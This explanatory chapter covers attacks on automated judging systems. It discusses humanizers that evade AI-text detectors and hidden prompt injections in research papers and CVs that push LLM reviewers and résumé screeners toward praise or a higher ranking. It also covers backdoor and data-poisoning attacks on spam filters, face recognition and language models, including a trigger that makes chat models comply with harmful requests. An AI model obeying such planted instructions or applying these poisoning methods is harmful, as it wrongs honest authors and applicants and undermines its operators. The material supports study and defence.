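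## Screening of essays, job applications and research papers

Universities, employers and scientific conferences use software to judge people by what they write. A student can reword a chatbot's essay until a detector classifies it as human-written. A job applicant can hide text in a CV to influence the language model that ranks it. Both are evasion attacks, and most of the people they harm are honest students, applicants and researchers who never see the altered text.

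### What detectors of machine-written text measure

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model can assign a probability to each word given the words before it, and chatbots tend to choose likely words. If the words of a text have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the text's perplexity is

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n)

Low perplexity means that the model could easily have predicted the words. In an invented example, a four-word phrase whose words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4 has a perplexity of 2.2, so a detector that flags anything below 4 would flag it. If the writer replaces one of the 0.5 words with an unusual synonym that has a probability of 0.02, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 5 and the phrase passes. Real detectors use much longer passages. Paraphrasing makes many such changes at once, much as word substitution does against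 a toxicity filter.

A paraphrased essay is only loosely an adversarial example, because a teacher may not be able to tell who wrote it either.

Other detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. The commercial detector Pangram splits a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags each window it rates more than 75% likely to contain machine-written text, according to NeurIPS (2026), a large machine learning conference that used it on submissions. The document's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a document can score 100% even if a person wrote some of its sentences.

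### Paraphrasing in 2023 and 2026

Early detectors of machine-written text took little effort to evade. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 college admission essays and ran them through seven detectors, which caught up to 100% of them. After they asked ChatGPT to make the language more literary, the detectors caught at most 13%. For machine-written scientific abstracts, the highest detection rate fell from 68% to 28%.

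Companies now sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite machine text to get it past detectors. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues tested one of them against Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (August 2026). They had a language model produce three new versions of each of 642 published abstracts from four disciplines. Pangram caught 81% to 87% of the machine versions before they were humanized, and GPTZero caught 56% to 62%. Afterwards, neither caught more than about 4%.

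That result may not last. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) used data from a public leaderboard on which seven commercial detectors score the output of 11 humanizers. In October 2026 the product that Karr and colleagues had tested came last, with an average score of 13% for looking human, while the best reached 96%. The texts, detectors and settings differed, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But a student who pays for a humanizer can't know whether it still works on the university's detector.

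Humanizers can also introduce errors. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. There were only 20 such documents per tool, and many of the changes only reworded text in quotation marks. Still, a wrong date may reveal that a student used a humanizer, even if the detector does not flag the essay.

Wang and colleagues also tested detectors on official American prose that language models had rewritten in an exaggerated machine style. Two perplexity-based detectors did worse than chance on rewrites by 2026 models. Given one human and one machine version, they would have picked the wrong one as machine-written more than 60% of the time. A general-purpose model asked who wrote the text did much better, even after the text had been humanized, but at its ordinary cut-off it attributed 24% of the human originals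 to AI.

### Writers working in a second language

Liang and colleagues' better-known test measured how often the same seven detectors flagged human writing as AI-generated. They used 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one.

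People writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words, which lowers perplexity. To test this explanation, the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays. The share flagged as machine-written fell to 11.77%, even though a machine had now edited them. Simplifying the American essays raised the share flagged to 56.65%.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, an already old language model. The two groups they compared differed in age and task as well as language, and the TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. The vocabulary experiment partly avoids the problem of mismatched groups because it compares each essay with an altered version of itself. However, ChatGPT had helped to write the simplified American essays, so flagging them was not clearly a mistake.

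It is uncertain whether current detectors still have this bias. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, August 2026) still cited the test on 91 essays. Karr and colleagues found that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots could have written them. This is encouraging, but they did not compare native with non-native writers, and a peer-reviewed abstract is more polished than a student's essay. A direct test would be to run today's detectors on old essays that both groups wrote for the same assignment.

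Non-native writers may now face a different risk, because they have good reason to ask a chatbot to improve their English and detectors often flag the result. Karr and colleagues found that after a model had reworked the prose of abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. The researchers call these light edits, but the model was told to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. When NeurIPS tested proofreading and light copy-editing on ten passages, Pangram flagged none. A student who uses a chatbot only to fix articles and verb endings is probably fairly safe from Pangram, though ten passages are too few to be sure.

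The detectors also flagged some recent abstracts that nobody had altered for the experiment. Pangram flagged 27% of those in theology and 2% of those in chemistry. Karr and colleagues link high scores to long, academic words, but neither detector flagged any of the 74 older theology abstracts. Style alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the flags on the recent ones, and some of those theologians may well have used AI.

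### How many accusations are false

The reliability of an accusation depends on how many cheats the detector catches as well as on how many honest students it flags. Suppose students hand in 10,000 essays, of which machines wrote 1,000, and the detector flags 1% of the 9,000 honest ones. If *m* is the share of machine-written essays, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of honest essays it flags, then the share of accusations that are false is

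f(1 − m) / (f(1 − m) + dm)

| Machine-written essays caught | Cheats accused | Honest students accused | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 40%, after paraphrasing | 400 | 90 | 18% |
| 4%, after effective humanizing | 40 | 90 | 69% |

Paraphrasing helps guilty students avoid being flagged but doesn't change how many honest students are flagged, so each accusation is weaker evidence. A disciplinary panel that learned to trust the detector when it caught 90% of cheats would be wrong twice as often if that rate fell to 40%, and it could not detect the change from the reports it receives.

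The false positive rate matters even more. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, notes that Pangram's own audits found a rate of about one in 10,000. At that rate, the detector would flag about one honest student in this example, and only 2% of accusations would be false even if it caught just 4% of the cheats. But the test on 306 old abstracts can't distinguish between the two scenarios, because finding no false positives in a sample that size is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

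An average false-positive rate can also hide a disadvantage to one group. If 1,000 of the 9,000 honest students are non-native writers, and the detector flags 5% of them but only 0.5% of the others, it still flags 90 honest students, or 1%. Fifty of those 90 are non-native writers, who make up only one-ninth of the honest students.

### Students who appealed

Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after working on it with a tutor from the university's support programme. His professor gave it zero and reported him because the detector Turnitin had returned an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI to write the essay, and two other detectors put the probability that it was AI-written at 0%. The university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal.

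A New York court annulled the finding in January 2026 and ordered the university to clear Newby's record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). The judge held that an email from the professor undermined the accusation. The professor had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision and had encouraged Newby to contest the charge. The university had also denied him an adviser and ignored the results from the other detectors, and the same official issued the finding and decided the appeal.

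The ruling did not settle whether Turnitin is reliable. According to Newsday, Adelphi called it "reliable, accurate" in its court filings and argued that the professor had also considered the essay's content. The two scores of 0% do not prove much either, since detectors miss a lot of machine text. Newby won mainly because the university had handled the case badly. His family said the legal fees for contesting the compulsory workshop ran to six figures, which few students could afford.

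In October 2026, a student at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed an F for allegedly submitting AI-generated work (Wallace, 2026, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*). Cases like these reach the news because the students appealed and won. Nobody knows how many innocent students accepted a penalty because an appeal seemed hopeless or too expensive.

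Some universities have stopped relying on detection software. Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026) lists Berkeley, Colorado State and Indiana among the universities that had already barred its use in misconduct cases. These decisions prevent accusations based on a score, but teachers can still suspect students because of how an essay reads, and nobody has measured how often those suspicions are wrong.

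Drafts, revision histories and a conversation in which the student explains the work are better evidence. Karr and colleagues recommend considering them together with any score. Gathering this evidence takes a teacher's time, though, and a student who wrote the essay in one sitting may have no drafts to show.

### Papers rejected by a detector

NeurIPS went further than most universities in 2026. Its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. The organisers ran the AI detector Pangram on all submissions and rejected 178 (18.4%), normally without appeal. For another 123, they asked for proof that people had done the substantive work, such as a version history from before and after any AI edits.

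The organisers first tested the detector on 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, and none scored 50% or more. They also switched to smaller text windows, which reduced the number of high scores. These steps make widespread errors unlikely, but the appeal rules were less careful. Authors whose papers scored between 80% and 90% could usually defend themselves, but not if a co-author had another paper rejected or if an author had submitted several papers alone. An honest researcher could therefore lose the chance to appeal because of a co-author's other paper.

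One rejected author ran Pangram on papers by the track's chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%, according to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*. The author may have used different settings, and most of these scores would not have led to rejection. But a score of 50% was enough to reject a paper whose authors had declared no use of AI, and NeurIPS rejected 22 papers on that ground.

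### Requests for praise hidden in research papers

Language models also judge writing directly, for instance by reviewing papers or ranking job applicants. The model receives its task and the document as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in the document as part of its instructions. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. If people can't see the sentence, the document is an adversarial example in the full sense.

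In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints, which are research papers posted before or during formal review. Most of the instructions requested praise and were written in white or tiny text. The papers came from researchers at 14 institutions in eight countries, according to *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025).

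One author withdrew his paper. iAfrica reports that a professor at Waseda University in Tokyo defended the practice as a response to "lazy reviewers" who use AI although conferences forbid it. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, supports this complaint with the case of an author who received what looked like a machine-written review. The reviewer stopped answering questions and recommended rejection, and the editors did not appoint a replacement.

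An author who wanted to expose a lazy reviewer could hide an instruction telling the reviewer's AI model to include a harmless, unusual phrase, then report the review that contained it. A hidden request for praise wouldn't expose the reviewer, and if it worked, the author would benefit from the laziness he complains about. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) drew the same distinction that month. Its *Publication Ethics* calls hidden requests for praise misconduct and compares them to offering a bribe, which is wrong even though reviewers aren't allowed to accept one. It permits hidden text that only detects AI use.

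ICML had already accepted a handful of papers with such requests. It reported the authors to its oversight bodies but let the papers stand, because the conference was about a week away and people had probably booked their travel.

In November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics paper after its authors confirmed hiding instructions in it, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes how Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for misconduct, found another hidden instruction in a preprint. The text was exactly the same colour as the graph around it, but he found it by searching the file for the word "ignore".

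### Conferences set traps for reviewers

ICML used the permitted kind of trap in 2026. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction to include both in any review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. The trap caught 506 of these reviewers, who had written 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews.

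Because the organisers chose the phrases at random, they could calculate how likely a human reviewer was to use both by accident. They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked every case. No detector that judges style can offer such a guarantee. A writer can use the same principle to prove that a company trained on an article, by planting a random number in it. But the method catches only careless reviewers, because others can escape it by rewriting the review or noticing the hidden text.

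ICML rejected 497 papers because a designated reviewer for each had broken the rule, which also penalized any co-authors. Other papers needed new reviewers. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference may give other conferences and journals the names of people who break its rules.

NeurIPS copied the method in 2026, hiding prompts in submitted papers to catch AI-written reviews, and nearly harmed authors who had done nothing wrong. Sören Auer, a computer scientist and reviewer, initially rejected a paper because he assumed its authors had planted the hidden instruction he found in it. He changed his mind after finding similar text in a second paper. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), he warns that other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it. When reviewers asked about the text, the organisers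 told them not to penalise the authors, but this did not help authors whose reviewers never asked.

### Do the requests work?

In tests before ICML's submission deadline, most leading models included the planted phrases more than 80% of the time. Adding a phrase is a smaller change than reversing a verdict, though, and hidden requests for praise have had mixed results. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) gives an increase in the average review score from 5.34 to 7.99, but hidden requests had no effect in its own trial when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism. *Publish to Perish* (2025) found no clear benefit from adding a simple request to rejected papers, because GPT-4o had already praised them without it. That test was very small, but it suggests that a reviewer who relies on a flattering model can harm good papers without any attack, by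 making weak ones look equally strong.

Authors may be able to raise AI review scores without hidden text. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded only the papers' abstracts and left the science unchanged. The best version of the attack succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the first AI review had recommended rejection. On a ten-point scale, ratings rose by an average of 1.31 with one reviewing model and 0.88 with another. Publishers can search for hidden white text, but a reworded abstract looks like ordinary editing and would be hard to call misconduct.

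### Hidden text in CVs

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured how much one added sentence could improve a job applicant's ranking. They asked two language models to rank ten invented CVs for an IT support job. The sentence either praised the applicant or told the model to rank the applicant above everyone else. In one test, all ten applicants were equally experienced. In another, five had ten years' experience and the other five had five years. The table gives the average number of places gained when a single applicant added the sentence.

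| Applicant who added it | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, order | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| One of the five more experienced | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| One of the five less experienced | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates could "occasionally" overtake stronger ones, which understates the effect of orders to DeepSeek. Five applicants out of ten can't have an average rank worse than eighth, so an average gain of 6.5 places moved the less experienced applicant to an average rank of 1.5 or better, usually ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience. Both models are now outdated, and employers' systems may give applicants' text less influence, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size.

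The benefit shrank as more applicants cheated, and with DeepSeek it almost disappeared once about 80% did. Baxi and colleagues conclude that screening becomes more resilient when manipulation is common. But they measured how much the cheats gained, not how much honest applicants lost. If eight of ten equal applicants add the sentence and the model ranks them all above the other two, then on average each cheat gains only one place while each honest applicant drops four.

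In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, or about 1%, for hidden text. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text contained only keywords, such as extra skills, with no instruction to a model. Some of the CVs dated from 2019, when applicants were presumably trying to fool ordinary keyword searches. In the collection that covers the longest period, the share of CVs with hidden text rose from between 0.6% and 0.8% to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in late 2025. The researchers suspect it fell because applicants had become more afraid of being caught.

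After checking samples by hand, the researchers estimated that 86.1% of the detector's flags were correct. If that rate held for the whole collection, about 280 of the 2,030 flagged CVs would have been flagged wrongly. Typical causes of false flags were decorative text in a template and watermark fragments left by a file converter. An applicant who downloaded a free template might not know it contained hidden text.

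A second detector compared an image of each page with the text that software extracts from the file. All 100 CVs in a sample that both detectors had flagged contained deliberate manipulation. An employer could therefore run the cheaper first detector on every CV and the second, which costs just over one cent per CV, only on those the first flags. This would spare most innocent applicants but miss some cheats, because 60% of the CVs that only the first detector flagged were also manipulated.

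Employers can also make hidden text useless. *ResumeShield* (2026) attributes the weakness to applicants' text entering the part of the model's input that carries instructions, and treats white letters and similar tricks as different ways of putting it there. Keeping applicants' text separate from the instructions should make hidden commands less effective, but it does little against hidden keywords, which look like ordinary information about the applicant. Hidden keywords would stop working too if the screening system read only what is visible on the page, though applicants could still exaggerate in the visible text, as they can when people read CVs.

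A rejected applicant is much less able to get a mistake corrected than a student is. Newby knew the accusation, the score and the name of the official who had decided his appeal. Someone who loses a place on a shortlist because another applicant hid a sentence in a CV, or whose own template triggers a false alarm, may receive only a standard rejection letter. If employers removed the hidden text and judged the rest of the CV, they would at least avoid automatically rejecting people with a faulty template.

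## Poisoned training data in face recognition and text filters

A poisoning attack changes a system by corrupting the data it learns from, and the damage can last until somebody retrains the system on clean data. Hiding text in a CV, by contrast, has to be repeated for every application. Spam filters were an early target because many of them keep learning from mail that strangers send.

### Spam that teaches a filter to block good mail

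Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) how an outsider could ruin SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words and doesn't need to falsify labels or break into a computer. When the recipient correctly labels the messages as spam, the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate mail that contains them.

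SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (typical of good mail) and 1 (typical of spam). If *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* the share of good messages that do, the score is

s / (s + h)

before a small correction for rare words. Suppose "invoice" appears in 5 of 1,000 spam messages and 50 of 1,000 good ones. The ratio of *s* to *h* is 0.1 and the score is 0.09, so the word counts strongly in a message's favour. The attacker then sends 100 messages containing "invoice", and the recipient labels them all as spam. The word now appears in 105 of 1,100 spam messages, the ratio rises to 1.9 and the score to 0.66. "Invoice" has become a mild sign of spam.

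Rarer words' scores change more. A surname that appeared in two of the 1,000 good messages and in no spam would go from a score of 0 to 0.98. The same 100 messages can shift the scores of tens of thousands of words at once, because each message can contain a whole dictionary.

Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a collection based on the emails of the energy company Enron. Their attack messages contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. Adding 101 of these messages, about 1% of the training data, made the filter misclassify 36% of the good mail. They judged that most users would then gain nothing from keeping the filter. Users who turn it off see all the spam, as the spammer intends.

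The figure of 1% understates the size of the attack. When attack messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages combined. A limit on message length might therefore stop the crudest version of the attack.

A narrower attack blocks a specific message. A company bidding for a contract could send the customer spam containing the names of a rival, its products and its staff, so that the filter blocks the rival's offer. The customer wouldn't know about the offer, and the rival might assume it had lost on price. Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on 20 target messages with an inbox of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

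One defence tests how each new message would affect the filter before adding it to the training data. In a small trial, it caught every dictionary message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not distinguish the narrower attack from ordinary spam, because that attack does no visible harm until the target message arrives. Another defence recalculated the filter's cut-offs after training. No good mail then went to the spam folder, but the filter marked almost all the real spam as "unsure", so the user had to sort it by hand.

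### Poisoning attempts against Gmail

Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to poison Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate, hoping the filter would learn to let such messages through. At least four large attempts took place between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any of them worked.

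These groups wanted the filter to miss spam, the opposite of what Nelson and colleagues were trying to achieve, and they needed false labels to teach it to. An operator can respond by limiting how much any one user contributes to the training data. If only the first ten reports from each account count, an attacker needs 10,000 accounts to submit 100,000 false reports. That makes the attack more expensive but still possible, since Bursztein also describes a busy black market in accounts. He recommends comparing each newly trained filter with the previous one on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it passes a fixed set of test messages.

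False reports can also hurt innocent people. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in app stores. If a platform trained its toxicity filter on unchecked user reports, a similar campaign could teach the filter to treat a person's harmless posts as abuse. Bursztein advises against letting reports lead directly to penalties.

### Sunglasses that unlock another identity

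Sharif and colleagues had to compute a separate eyeglass pattern for each wearer. With a backdoor planted through poisoned training data, ordinary shop-bought glasses can work for anyone, because the network has learned to respond to them.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in a face recognition network without knowing its design or seeing its other training pictures. They digitally added purple sunglasses to photographs of various people and labelled them all as the same target person. The training set had about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. When 57 of those pictures were poisoned, the network identified about 90% of faces in the purple sunglasses as the target. Other glasses did not trigger the backdoor. The network's accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with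 97.83% for a network trained without poisoned pictures.

An attacker who wanted only one photograph to pass as the target needed even less poisoned data. Five slightly varied copies of it, labelled as the target, worked in all ten trials. But Chen and colleagues tested this with further copies of the same photograph, and a new picture taken in different light would be a harder test.

The 57 poisoned pictures were less than 0.01% of the collection, but roughly a tenth of those labelled as the target, since the average person had about 470 pictures. Anyone checking the target's folder would have found dozens of strangers in identical sunglasses. To make the sunglasses harder to notice, Chen and colleagues blended them into the training pictures at 20% strength. They then used them at full strength in the attack. This still worked with 57 pictures, although the strangers' faces would have remained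 in the wrong folder. Thin-framed reading glasses were a weaker trigger. When blended in the same way, the large version succeeded only 7.25% of the time with 57 pictures, and it took 577 pictures to get every design above 90%.

Results with real glasses varied from person to person. Researchers photographed five people wearing sunglasses and, separately, reading glasses. For two of them, the sunglasses worked in every photograph after the researchers added 40 poisoned pictures to the training data. For the other three, the sunglasses failed in some photographs even with 200 poisoned pictures.

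### Stickers, tattoos and bandanas

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested everyday objects as triggers more thoroughly. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven objects, and trained three kinds of network on them. A quarter of the training pictures showed people wearing the trigger and were labeled with the target's name. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the three networks.

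| Trigger | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 96–100% | 90–98% |
| Sunglasses | 94–100% | 99–100% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 95–99% | 90–99% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 95–99% | 90–99% |
| White tape | 81–98% | 94–98% |
| Bandana | 98–99% | 94–100% |
| Clip-on earrings | 58–85% | 63–92% |

Clean networks were right at least 99% of the time, so a loss of accuracy would have revealed some of these backdoors, but the sunglasses backdoor caused almost no loss. Earrings worked poorly as a trigger because face recognition networks rely most on the middle of the face. When the researchers digitally moved the sunglasses off the face, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 81%.

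The collection was so small that a quarter of it was only about 143 pictures, not many more than Chen and colleagues needed. Few attackers could corrupt a quarter of a company's training data, however. In another test, the attacker supplied the pictures of ten out of 75 people and poisoned a quarter of those pictures. Sunglasses still activated the backdoor every time and bandanas 98% of the time, while white tape fell to 68%. The attacker doesn't need to photograph anyone wearing the trigger, since digitally added sunglasses and bandanas trained a backdoor that the real objects could activate.

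### From one network to a whole system

Both experiments, like the 2016 tests of eyeglass frames, used networks that choose a name from a fixed list. Voth and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that backdoors designed for fixed lists performed poorly in systems that compare embeddings. The researchers got the backdoors to work by changing the formula that guides training, which an attacker who only supplies pictures can't do.

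Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, then showed that corrupted data can be enough. Their poisoned pictures teach the network to give nearly the same embedding to every face that carries the trigger. If *x₁* and *x₂* are pictures of any two people and adding *t* stands for wearing the trigger, the attacker wants

cos(e(x₁ + t), e(x₂ + t)) ≥ τ

An accomplice first enrols while wearing the trigger. After that, anyone who wears it can pass as the accomplice. A morphed passport photograph also creates a false reference, but it works only for people who resemble the photograph.

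To reach the embedding network, a picture has to pass a face detector and a liveness check. Le Roux and colleagues measured how often an attack gets through the whole chain by multiplying three rates, which are the shares of triggered faces that the software detects, accepts as live and wrongly matches. They put a backdoor into one component at a time. These are results for one of the 20 systems they assembled:

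| Component with the backdoor | Trigger | Detected | Accepted as live | Matched | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding network | Small patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Embedding network | Wave pattern over the face | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Liveness check | Wave pattern over the face | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
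| Face detector | Wave pattern over the face | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |

The small patch almost always fooled the embedding network, but the liveness check stopped about four in five attempts, even though it wasn't designed to detect backdoors. Testing the embedding network alone would have greatly overstated the danger. The attack on the detector is more worrying. Its trigger made the detector misplace the eyes, nose and mouth, so the software rotated the face wrongly before passing it on. The unaltered liveness check and embedding network had probably never been trained on such crooked faces, and they accepted and matched nearly all of them.

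The wave pattern is a faint digital overlay that covers the whole face, so nobody can wear it. For a physical test, Le Roux and colleagues trained an embedding network to respond to a beige sticky note and photographed ten people holding one. The attack passed every stage of the recognition system about 70% of the time when the two pictures being matched were taken on the same day, but only about 20% of the time when they were taken on different days, probably because the light had changed. An attacker who enrols an accomplice months before trying to get in should expect something closer to the lower rate. The attack also failed when a hand covered two sides of the note.

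A liveness check can also learn to accept particular fakes. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes adding features from a spoofed picture to training pictures of live faces, with no change that a person reviewing the data could see.

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls poisoning the training data "far from feasible", since attackers often don't know which system they face. This objection applies strongly to outsiders but less to an employee who collects training pictures or a supplier who sells the finished model. The paper proposes an attack that leaves the model unchanged, in which an accomplice enrols wearing a specially computed mask pattern and others later wear the same pattern to match the accomplice's record. In Le Roux and colleagues' tests, this got through the chain 23.6% of the time, slightly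 more often than the small patch did with a backdoor. A criminal who can arrange a false enrolment may therefore not need to poison anything, though the mask is larger and easier to notice than the patch.

### Backdoors in text classifiers

Developers of text classifiers usually download a language model that somebody else has trained on general text, then fine-tune it (train it further) on their own labelled examples. An attacker can poison either the original training or the fine-tuning.

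*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), by Kurita and colleagues, studied an attack in which someone publishes a model whose parameters already contain a backdoor and waits for others to build classifiers on it. Fine-tuning changes the parameters and might erase the backdoor, so the attacker adds a term to the training objective that helps it survive. A follow-up, *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), tested such attacks on spam filters and on classifiers that sort film reviews into positive and negative. The attacker prepared the model with one collection of reviews and the victim fine-tuned it on another, to simulate an attacker who had never seen the victim's data.

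If poisoned fine-tuning data contains the trigger, a developer who notices that one odd phrase always comes with the same label can search for it and delete those examples. Eric Wallace and colleagues avoided this in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2021) by using gradients to compute examples that push the model's parameters in the desired direction without mentioning the trigger. Fifty of these examples made a classifier frequently rate texts containing "James Bond" as positive, although none of the fifty contained the name. In 2025 Bouaziz and colleagues applied a similar idea to the general text that language models learn from.

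### How few documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a few bad documents can harm a large language model, even though it learns from so much text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, as is usual.

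Each poisoned document began with ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and then random words. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data included 250 such documents, but none did with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Success did not depend on this percentage, since the largest models were not much harder to poison than the smallest.

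The trigger only turned the model's output into gibberish, and without it the model wrote normally. It didn't make the model reveal data, follow an attacker's orders or approve an abusive comment. If a comment contained the trigger, a moderation tool built on such a model would probably fail visibly, by returning nonsense instead of a verdict. The website's error handling would then determine whether the comment appeared.

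In separate experiments, one trigger made a model switch from English to German, and another, added during fine-tuning, made chat models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. In both cases the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, even when the researchers increased the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. None of the experiments tested a text classifier.

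Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a language model into a chatbot. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had planted it. The study therefore shows that planting a simple backdoor takes few documents, but not how many it would take to plant one that still works in a finished product.

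Le Roux and colleagues found that a backdoor in a face recognition network worked almost perfectly when 0.05% of the training pictures were poisoned and failed at 0.01%. The network trained on batches of 1,024 pictures, so a poisoned picture appeared in about every second batch at the higher rate and about every tenth at the lower rate. They suspect that at the lower rate the network forgot the trigger before the next poisoned picture appeared. If so, adding more clean pictures could protect a face recognition network. They recommend large training collections with a limit on the number of pictures per person.

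### Raising errors for one group

An attacker can also use poisoning to make a model worse for one group of people, by adding mislabeled training examples that resemble that group's data. Suppose a toxicity filter flags 5% of harmless comments, and speakers of one dialect write 5% of all harmless comments. If poisoning raises the error rate for that dialect to 25%, the overall rate rises only to 6%. A developer who checked only the overall rate might attribute the increase to chance.

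The early experiments used tables of personal data. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) made a model's errors more unequal between groups, using data on whether American defendants reoffended. Mehrabi and colleagues (2021) did the same with data on reoffending, credit and drug use. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021), Jagielski and colleagues extended the method to pictures and text, raising errors for chosen groups in a model that guesses gender from a face and for clusters of similar texts in a model that classifies film reviews.

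The attack therefore works on both kinds of data. But the experiments tested guessing gender rather than recognising a person, and used clusters of film reviews rather than groups of people, so they don't establish how well someone could poison a face matcher against one ethnic group or a toxicity filter against one dialect.

Against a simple filter that scores words as SpamBayes does, the second attack might work by adding many abusive training messages that contain words common in one dialect and rare elsewhere. The filter would learn to treat those words as signs of abuse. Filters already penalise African American English because of ordinary bias in their training data, so an operator who noticed the pattern might not suspect an attack.

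*Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) describes an attack that causes face recognition networks to make errors only on specific people. The attacker edits the network's parameters directly, so searching the training data would not reveal the attack.

### Looking for a hidden trigger

Since ordinary accuracy tests usually miss backdoors, specialised detectors look for other signs, such as training pictures that activate unusual parts of the network. Wenger and colleagues tested four of these detectors on their physical triggers, and all performed badly. One found no backdoor in networks that responded to bandanas or tattoos. Another found about 40% of the poisoned pictures, but deleting those and retraining the network reduced the attack's success rate by less than two percentage points.

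Earlier tests used digital patterns, which look unlike anything else in a photograph. Sunglasses and bandanas appear in ordinary pictures, so the network processes them similarly whether or not they are triggers. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes makeup as another trigger that is hard to detect for this reason.

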